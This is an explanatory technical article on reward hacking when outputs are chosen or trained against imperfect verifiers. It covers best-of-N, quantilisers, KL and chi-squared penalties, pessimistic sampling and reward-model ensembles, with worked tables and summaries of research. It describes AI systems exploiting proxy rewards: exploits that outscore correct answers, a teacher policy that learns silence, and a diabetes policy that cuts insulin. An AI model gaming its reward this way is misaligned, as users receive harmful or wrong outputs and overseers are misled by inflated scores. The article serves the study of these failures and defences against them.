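A faulty score can do harm even when no model is trained on it. In best-of-N, a model writes N responses to one prompt, a verifier scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The verifier is often a reward model, trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer. Developers use best-of-N for code, mathematics and chat, and some planners similarly choose among plans simulated in a world model.

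Picking the best of N samples doesn't change the model's weights, so the probability that any one sample is an exploit stays the same. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one exploit appears. If an exploit gets the top score, it becomes the output, even if the other N − 1 responses are all correct.

### Why the top score can mislead

Each score is the response's true quality plus an error. Picking the highest-scoring response favours both high quality and large positive errors, so the chosen response's score usually overstates its quality.

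This overstatement does not necessarily make the chosen response worse. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then on average half of the winner's score is quality and half is error. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 raises the average winning score from 3.55 to 5.45 and the winner's average quality from 1.77 to 2.72.

Suppose the model also produces an exploit once in 10,000 responses. The exploit's true quality is −3, but the verifier scores it above everything else.

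| N | Average quality without the exploit | Chance that the exploit wins | Average quality with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 1.79 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63% | −0.89 |

Average quality peaks at about 1.9 near N = 400. A developer who tested the system with N = 100 would see the exploit in about 1% of outputs and might reasonably conclude that more samples would help.

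The difference comes from the upper tails of the quality and error distributions, which describe how quickly very high values become rare. A score of 5 could come from an error of 5 on an average response, or from a quality of 2.5 and an error of 2.5. When both distributions are normal, the second is far more likely, because one extreme value is much rarer than two moderate ones. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality does, an error of 5 is nearly as common as an error of 2.5, so a very high score is weak evidence of high quality. As N grows, the winner's average quality then moves back towards that of an average response. It falls below that level only if the largest errors occur on bad responses, as they do with the exploit.

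*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general version of this result for answers that are simply right or wrong. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of answers at the very top of the score range that are correct, so a verifier's accuracy on lower-scoring answers becomes irrelevant. In the paper's tests on MATH-500, picking the answer that a combination of weak verifiers scored highest reached 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method reached only about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single call to a judge.

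### Curves fitted to reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this rise and fall. Because human labels were too expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then selected responses by the proxy's score.

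They measured how far selection had moved the output from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N, this has an exact formula. If u is a response's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, then the winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1), which gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The true reward, measured relative to the starting policy, followed the curve

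R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better true reward. Making the policy larger barely changed where the peak occurred.

KL grows only with the logarithm of N, so the decline can be very slow. A peak at d = 2 corresponds to about N = 150, but losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples. The exploit in the table above causes damage much faster, between N = 1,000 and N = 10,000. The smooth curve describes average behaviour for a particular family of reward models, so one rare exploit could still cause a sudden collapse.

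Gao and colleagues also point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain their results, because with such errors the true reward would never fall. Either the errors had a different distribution or they depended on the response.

Reinforcement learning against the same proxies followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), and needed far more KL to reach the same proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits methods that train directly on preference comparisons, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model.

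The original study found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The data impose a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 2M responses is on average at most √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-N and for another method of shifting the policy towards high scores.

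Since KL is about ln N − 1, the rule implies that the largest useful N grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The theory gives a point beyond which more samples stop helping, but doesn't predict how far quality falls after that.

### The ceiling for pass/fail verifiers

A test suite gives no top score, since every program that passes looks equally good. The usual procedure is to sample until one passes. Suppose that a response is correct with probability p, and that the verifier accepts correct responses at a rate TPR and wrong ones at a rate FPR. A single sample is then both correct and accepted with probability a = TPR·p, and accepted at all with probability s = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p). The chance that at least one of N samples passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N, and an accepted sample is correct with probability a/s. The chance of ending with a correct response is therefore

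(a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)^N].

As N grows, this rises towards a/s, the share of accepted samples that are correct. More sampling can't raise it above a/s, because every accepted sample is equally likely to be wrong. The next table uses a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones.

| Chance that one sample is correct | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 78% | 83% | 83% |
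| 1% | 1% | 8% | 17% | 17% |

If the verifier had no false positives, the ceiling would be 100%, even if it rejected many correct answers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on MBPP and on HumanEval, a similar set of programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some of these models, the ceiling was below the accuracy of a single attempt by the stronger model GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling would have let them match it.

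In this formula, extra samples never lower the chance of a correct answer on any one problem, but they can still do harm if delivering a wrong program is worse than delivering nothing. Easy problems get an accepted program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model of this to Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of problems are easy, and Llama solves the easy ones 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. With these numbers, the best limit is two attempts if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and one attempt if it does twice as much harm.

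Stroebl and colleagues' direct measurements also show that the best number of attempts is small. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, none of the four models they plotted gained from more than five attempts. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to try at all. When it was small, some model families could benefit from many more attempts, but the researchers couldn't explain why the families differed.

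Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval and MBPP samples and also ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests, a set of competition problems, against each problem's public tests. In all three collections, the tests accepted a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs. On HumanEval, this share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

This result and the earlier finding that weaker models have more false positives can both be true, because the two studies divide by different totals. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Suppose a strong model is correct 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its mistakes. Only 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is correct 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its mistakes, 12% of its accepted programs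 are wrong. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests catch a smaller share of them. A false positive rate measured on one model therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

### Choosing how many samples to draw

If quality rises and then falls with N, a developer can try to stop at the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the peak the hacking threshold and propose a method, HedgeTune, for finding it. The developer collects a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, and ranks them by proxy score from 0 to 1. If r(u) is the average true reward at rank u, best-of-N earns

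∫ r(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition

∫ r(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0,

which a computer can solve without generating any more responses.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as N grows, the true reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it also requires r(u) to change direction at most once. Suppose responses are good if they rank between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and worthless otherwise. The chance of a good response is 40% at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 7% at N = 30 and 95% at N = 3,000. A search that stopped at the first peak would choose N = 3.

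The method also depends on having enough audited responses. If an exploit occurs once in 10,000 responses, a calibration set of 10,000 will contain no example of it 37% of the time, and the calculated N will then be too large.

Another option is to keep N fixed and choose less greedily. Soft best-of-N selects each response with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 it picks one of the N at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues altered the scores so that responses in the top 5% were ranked in the wrong order. With a well-chosen λ, soft selection got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

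They then trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. Where reward hacking appeared, tuning either the number of samples N or λ recovered the peak true reward. Some reward models disagreed with the true reward from the start, and for those it was best not to select at all.

The right acceptance threshold also depends on N. Iyengar studied an agent that repairs real software and a language-model verifier that scores each patch. With only one attempt per issue, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct and there were no others to use instead. A planner calibrated on a small labelled sample used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Its results were 0.33 percentage points below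 the best choices in hindsight, compared with 2.62 points for a fixed threshold of 0.5.

### Coverage and pessimism

Even the best N may leave much of the achievable reward unclaimed. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare best-of-N with the best result that any selection method could guarantee. Their analysis uses two quantities. One is the verifier's average squared error on responses from the base model,

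ε² = average of (score − true reward)².

The other is the coverage coefficient, which measures how well the base model π₀ covers some better policy π* that the method tries to match:

C = average over responses y from π* of π*(y)/π₀(y).

If π* always gives one particular response, and the base model gives that response 1% of the time, C is 100. If π* samples only correct responses, in the same proportions as the base model, and the base model is correct 10% of the time, C is 10.

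A small ε² offers little protection at large N, because errors on rare responses barely affect it. Suppose the only errors are on an exploit that has probability 0.0001, a score of 1 and a true reward of 0. Then ε² is 0.0001. Best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely as under the base model, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the chosen responses is at most √(N·ε²). This bound is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000, which is large enough for the whole score to be error.

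Best-of-N therefore has two sources of loss compared with π*. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the total is at most

C/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term, the risk of missing good responses, shrinks as N grows, while the second, the risk of choosing an overrated one, increases. For C = 10 and ε² = 0.0001, both terms equal 0.1 at N = 100. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss much below √(C·ε²), which is about 0.03 here. They also construct problems on which the loss of best-of-N stays well above that limit for every N.

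The difficulty is that N does two jobs. It determines how thoroughly the method searches and also how strongly it trusts the score. Huang and colleagues separate these in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which has a second parameter, β, for caution:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these responses equals 1.
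3. Give each response the weight w = max(0, (score − λ)/β). Responses below the cutoff get zero. The largest possible weight is W = (highest possible score − λ)/β.
4. Draw another N responses and go through them one at a time, accepting each with probability w/W. Return the first one accepted, or one further draw from the base model if none is.

Step 4 is rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another. It makes each response about w times as likely as under the base model. The resulting distribution approximates the one that maximises the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the base model, a measure of distance that penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses. The method can't multiply a response's probability by more than W, however many samples it draws.

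Suppose the base model gives good answers 10% of the time, the exploit 0.01% of the time and poor answers otherwise. Good answers score 0.9, poor ones 0.1 and the exploit 1. With β = 0.05, the cutoff is about 0.4. Good answers get a weight of about 10 and the exploit about 12, so the method returns the exploit about 0.12% of the time. Best-of-N returns it 1% of the time at N = 100 and 63% of the time at N = 10,000.

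The result still depends on β. A smaller β makes the method greedier, and when β is below 0.00001, the cutoff rises above 0.9, so only exploits remain.

For any β, once N is larger than roughly 1/β, the loss compared with π* is at most of order

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β.

None of these terms grows with N. Setting β = √(ε²/C) makes them equal, and the total is then within a constant factor of the limit for any method. However, choosing this β requires C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

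Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, using 8,192 samples per problem. They tuned β and left N at its full value. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for each of four reward models.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
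| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the better ones. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the answers were simply right or wrong. Under their theory, a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal in that case. They expect larger gains on finer measures of quality, such as whether a whole proof is correct, but didn't test this.

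*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a different pessimistic method. The method's accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as N grew, while standard best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell.

### The case for best-of-N under a different criterion

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by measuring success with win rate instead of average true reward. Win rate is the probability that the chosen response is better than a fresh response from the base model, with ties counting half. They also replace squared error with pairwise error, which is how often the verifier ranks two ordinary responses differently from the true reward.

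They defend the change by arguing that reward models learn from comparisons, so the numerical size of a reward may have little meaning. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which sample best-of-N picks. They prove that, under the new criterion, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and that InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse.

The two results are compatible because the problems on which best-of-N did badly involve rare responses with large differences in reward, and such responses barely affect the win rate. If a system returns an exploit 1% of the time, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point, whether the exploit is a clumsy answer or a program that deletes the user's files. Average reward can reflect that difference. Win rate is therefore better suited to comparing chat responses than to tasks where a rare failure can do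 serious harm.

Sriraman and Block agree that too large an N still causes reward hacking, since their bound on the loss also has a term that grows with N. To address this, they draw N responses and return one at random from the top 1/M by score, a form of quantilisation. With M = 100, the exploit with probability 0.0001 has a 1% chance of being returned at both N = 100 and N = 10,000. At N = 10,000, the method chooses among the top 100 responses, of which on average one is an exploit. A larger M selects more strongly for good responses but proportionally increases the chance of returning the exploit. Because M needs tuning just as N does, Sriraman and Block expect developers to keep using ordinary best-of-N unless they need performance that doesn't decline as N grows.

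## Keeping the policy close to a trusted one

Conservative sampling limits how far a new policy's behaviour may move from a base policy that the designer trusts. For example, Sriraman and Block's method returns a random response from the top-scoring 1%. Limiting this movement controls harm relative to the base policy, so it helps only if the base policy rarely does the harmful thing.

### The quantiliser

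Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser as an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantiliser ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction of a base distribution (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). This distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it.

Write π₀(a) for the base's probability of action a, and q for the fraction kept. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q so that they sum to 1. Every action therefore satisfies π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

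Σ π(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a)·c(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base's. This bound holds however the actions are ranked, even if the most harmful ones get the highest scores.

A quantiliser with q = 0.01 selects an exploit with a base probability of 0.0001 at most 1% of the time. The rate is 1% if the exploit scores in the top 1%, and zero if it scores lower.

Taylor also showed that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. Because the guarantee covers every possible kind of harm, including harm that only one action causes, no action can be more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted policy. A quantiliser does best within that limit because it raises the probability of the highest-utility actions to the limit and never takes the others.

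### Where the bound gives no protection

The bound is useless if the base policy already hacks often enough. If it hacked 1.2% of the time, the share of hacks in Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning data, the bound on a quantiliser's hack rate with q = 0.01 would be 120%. If the hacks also scored highest, they would fill the top 1%, and the quantiliser would always hack.

The bound also gives little protection against rare but very large harms. Suppose the base does something once in a billion actions that causes a trillion units of harm. Its average harm is 1,000 units per action, and the quantiliser's could be 100,000. If harm has no upper limit, the base's average may be infinite, and the bound then places no limit on the quantiliser's harm. MIRI mentions a related weakness in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Equally large benefits may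 offset the base's large harms, but a quantiliser can multiply the harms without multiplying the benefits.

The limit also weakens when it is applied to each choice separately. Quantilising two successive actions with q = 1/8 can make a particular pair 64 times as likely, whereas quantilising the pair as a single choice can make it only 8 times as likely. A language model that could double the probability of each token could make a particular 30-token response about a billion times as likely. The limit therefore has to apply to a whole response, or to an agent's whole episode.

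*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. For language models, developers usually use the model from before reinforcement learning as the trusted distribution, which therefore includes any hacks in that model's training data.

### KL limits an average

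In training, developers more often subtract a penalty from the reward. The usual objective is

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL(π‖π₀) is the average of ln(π/π₀) over responses from the new policy. Because this averages the logarithm of the ratio, a huge increase in a rare response costs little if the response stays fairly uncommon. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the approximate cost of raising a response's probability from p to a much larger but still small α as α·ln(α/p).

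The table shows the exact divergence from the trusted policy when an exploit's probability rises from 0.01% and the probabilities of all other responses shrink in proportion. The last column uses the chi-squared divergence, which averages π/π₀ − 1 instead of log(π/π₀).

| New probability of the exploit | Increase | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 times | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 100 times | 0.04 | 0.98 |
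| 10% | 1,000 times | 0.60 | 99.8 |
| 50% | 5,000 times | 3.9 | 2,499 |

A KL of 0.04 is very small for this field. Picking the best of 100 samples, for example, has a KL of 3.6. Picking this way raises this exploit's probability to at most about 1%, but another policy with a KL of 3.6 could produce the exploit 47% of the time.

What a KL penalty permits also depends on the rewards. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the best policy under the objective, which is

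π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

With pass/fail rewards, the probability of every accepted response relative to every rejected one increases by a factor of e^(1/β). Suppose that, on a hard prompt, the base policy produces the exploit 0.01% of the time and never produces a correct answer.

| β | Factor gained by accepted responses | Exploit's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
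| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | nearly 100% |

The result is better on a prompt where the base policy gives correct answers 10% of the time. Training multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and the exploit by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 1,000 to 1, and at β = 0.1 the exploit makes up only 0.1% of the final output. A KL penalty can therefore preserve a good base policy's preference for correct answers, provided that exploits don't receive a higher reward. If the exploit received a reward of 1 and a correct answer 0.6, the exploit's probability relative to correct answers would increase by a factor of 55 at the same β.

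### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential function as its size grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the base policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

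For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² under the base policy. A policy that raises this chance to 10/t adds about 10 or more to the average reward, because each of those rewards is worth at least t. By the approximate formula, its KL is (10/t)·ln(10t), which is 0.09 for t = 1,000 and 0.00016 for t = 1,000,000. Targeting rarer and larger rewards can therefore make the KL negligible while still adding about 10 or more to the average reward.

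This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t), the log-ratio grows roughly in proportion to t. The KL divergence is then about (10/t)·t = 10, however large t is.

In the heavy-tailed case, the new policy behaves like the base nearly all the time. If its extra reward comes from errors, its true reward stays close to the base's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing, which is milder than the collapses in accuracy seen in some training experiments. They also prove that weakening the penalty eventually raises true reward without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit.

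To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Scores of random text were more ambiguous for the larger reward model. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

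This is reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably depend on response quality, which would break the independence assumption. Pass/fail verifiers avoid the heavy-tail problem because their rewards are bounded, but they remain vulnerable to ordinary exploits, as the example with a reward of at most 1 shows.

### When the base policy is an imitation

A language model trained on human text only approximates the behavior of the people who wrote it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy kept close to such a model can still behave differently from those people.

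Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 0.1% because the training data can't rule it out. Standard training hardly discourages this, since KL(person‖imitator) is only 0.001. A policy that takes the action 1% of the time has a KL of just 0.014 from the imitator, even though its KL from the person is infinite because the person never takes that action.

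Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives simpler ones more weight. For any explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event, and then predicts that the demonstrator will start maximising the reward. Both fit the data equally well. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the second explanation has about a millionth of the first one's weight. A policy that follows the second explanation therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues after the switch. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events scarcer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

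They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. A policy played a teacher talking to a student simulated by Mixtral, and earned more reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone. Each 256-token conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20. With a budget of 20, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns. Continued silence added little after that because the base model also gave it a high probability.

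GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the trained one 84.7% of the time under the smaller KL budget and 88.7% under the larger. Spreading the same total budget over longer conversations allowed less KL per token on average, but silence stayed about as common under the smaller budget and became more common under the larger one. A low average KL per token is therefore poor evidence that behaviour has stayed normal.

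The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can switch to simple behaviour that would be very rare in a human teacher while staying close to the trusted one, but not that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to test the full prediction.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. If three such models give an action probabilities of 10%, 5% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator. The imitator's probabilities no longer sum to 1, and the policy asks a human for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how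 to approximate this imitator well for large models.

### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence penalises large ratios more heavily than the KL does. In the table above, moving from a 100-fold to a 1,000-fold increase multiplies the KL by about 16 and the chi-squared divergence by about 100. The chi-squared divergence is one less than the coverage coefficient, so penalising it discourages responses that the base policy covers poorly. InferenceTimePessimism uses the same penalty when choosing among samples.

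Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply it to training on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It treats β·ln(π/π₀) as a response's implied reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. Their method, χPO, combines the two penalties, which changes the implied reward to

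β · [π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀)].

Ignoring the constant, an implied reward of 10β corresponds to a 22,026-fold increase in probability under DPO but only about an 8-fold increase under χPO.

In theory, χPO needs only enough data to cover the good policy it is trying to match. Methods without this kind of pessimism generally need data that cover every policy they might consider, because they can select a badly covered policy whose reward is overestimated. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds without the restrictive assumptions of earlier pessimistic methods. The guarantee still assumes that the preferences reflect the true reward, so more data from raters who consistently favour padding would not remove the padding.

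### Limiting the states a policy visits

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan drop the assumption that the proxy is accurate. They ask only that, across the states and actions the base policy visits, the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r. If G is a policy's gain in proxy reward over the base, and both gains are measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base, then

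true gain ≥ (1/r) · [G − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

For r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 instead, the bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

The formula suggests subtracting √χ² times a coefficient proportional to √(1 − r²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that this keeps the policy closer to the base when the correlation r is weak. Setting the coefficient this way requires estimating r, and therefore some audits of the base policy's true reward.

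The divergence here compares how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions they choose in each state, so it can miss small changes that accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy included the cost of insulin, and a policy learned to give slightly less of it each time. Its choices stayed close to the base policy's, but patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they differ for agents that take many steps in an environment.

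Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. In the chatbot environment, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward.

| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
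| Pandemic restrictions | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes treatment (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering game | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty led to severe hacking in every environment, and every penalty in the table prevented most of the damage. Comparing visited states seems to have mattered more than replacing KL with chi-squared. In diabetes treatment, a KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared. The difference in the chatbot environment is also small compared with the variation between runs.

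These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A developer who could measure true reward that well might train on it instead. Chi-squared and state-based penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so they should be easier to tune with only a few audits.

### Pessimism from several reward models

Another approach is to lower the reward when several reward models disagree. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) compares four ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The next table applies these to invented scores from five models.

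| Response | Scores | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit of one model | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Exploit of all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar but excellent answer | 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Every rule ranks the ordinary answer above the exploit that fools one model, but none helps with the exploit that fools all five. Because the models disagree about the excellent answer, the two most cautious rules also rank it below the ordinary one.

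Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times to see how much the resulting reward models differed. For each size and task, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue.

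Ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Taking the minimum of the members' scores generally did worse than other ways of combining them. Some hacks persisted with every ensemble. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

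Coste and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about ensembles, but Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the earlier work used synthetic preference labels, while their own study used human labels and looked for specific hacks. Human raters can give every model in an ensemble the same bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the policy approaches the one that is best for the models' average reward, so any bias in that average also biases the policy.

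Disagreement among reward functions can also be a reason to explore more widely. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) sample several responses and several reward functions, and score the set of responses under each function by its best response. If five equally likely functions each reward a different response, the best policy produces each response 20% of the time. This is sensible if the functions represent users with different tastes. But if one function is wrong, the policy produces the response that exploits it 20% of the time. Taking the median or minimum reward across the functions would give that response no reward.

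### What caution costs

A limit that blocks rare exploits also blocks rare good solutions. The quantiliser that caps a 0.01% exploit at 1% puts the same cap on a correct solution that starts at 0.01%. Under the KL penalty at β = 0.1, either could reach 69%. Chi-squared penalises any large increase in a rare response's probability more heavily than KL does, which makes it safer but worse for discovery.

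Keeping the policy close to the base policy can prevent most of the available improvement. In the pandemic task, training on the true reward improved on the base policy by 9.6 points, while training with the chi-squared penalty on states and actions gained only 1.1. In traffic control and diabetes treatment, the same penalty recovered more than 80% of the available improvement. The penalty prevents more of the improvement when good policies are far from the base policy.

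Finding a penalty strength that works can also be hard. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. They instead used a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), limiting optimisation will probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

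A developer can recover some of this loss by using the new policy as the base for another round of training, if audits show that it is safe. If each round can raise a response's probability by at most 100-fold, two rounds can raise it by up to 10,000-fold. Without the audits, exploits can become more likely by the same factor. More rounds don't help with a response that has zero probability.

### What regularisation can't guarantee

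Moya and colleagues show how much protection a KL penalty alone provides. The trained policy's probability of hacking can differ from the reference policy's by at most √(KL/2). In idealised training that starts at the reference policy, KL stays below (1 − m)/β, where m is the initial acceptance rate and β is the penalty's weight.

Suppose m is 50% and the developer wants these bounds to guarantee that hacking rises by no more than 10 percentage points. KL must then stay below 0.02, which requires β = 25. With a penalty that strong, the best policy's acceptance rate rises only from 50% to 51%. These bounds describe the worst case, and real training may do much better.

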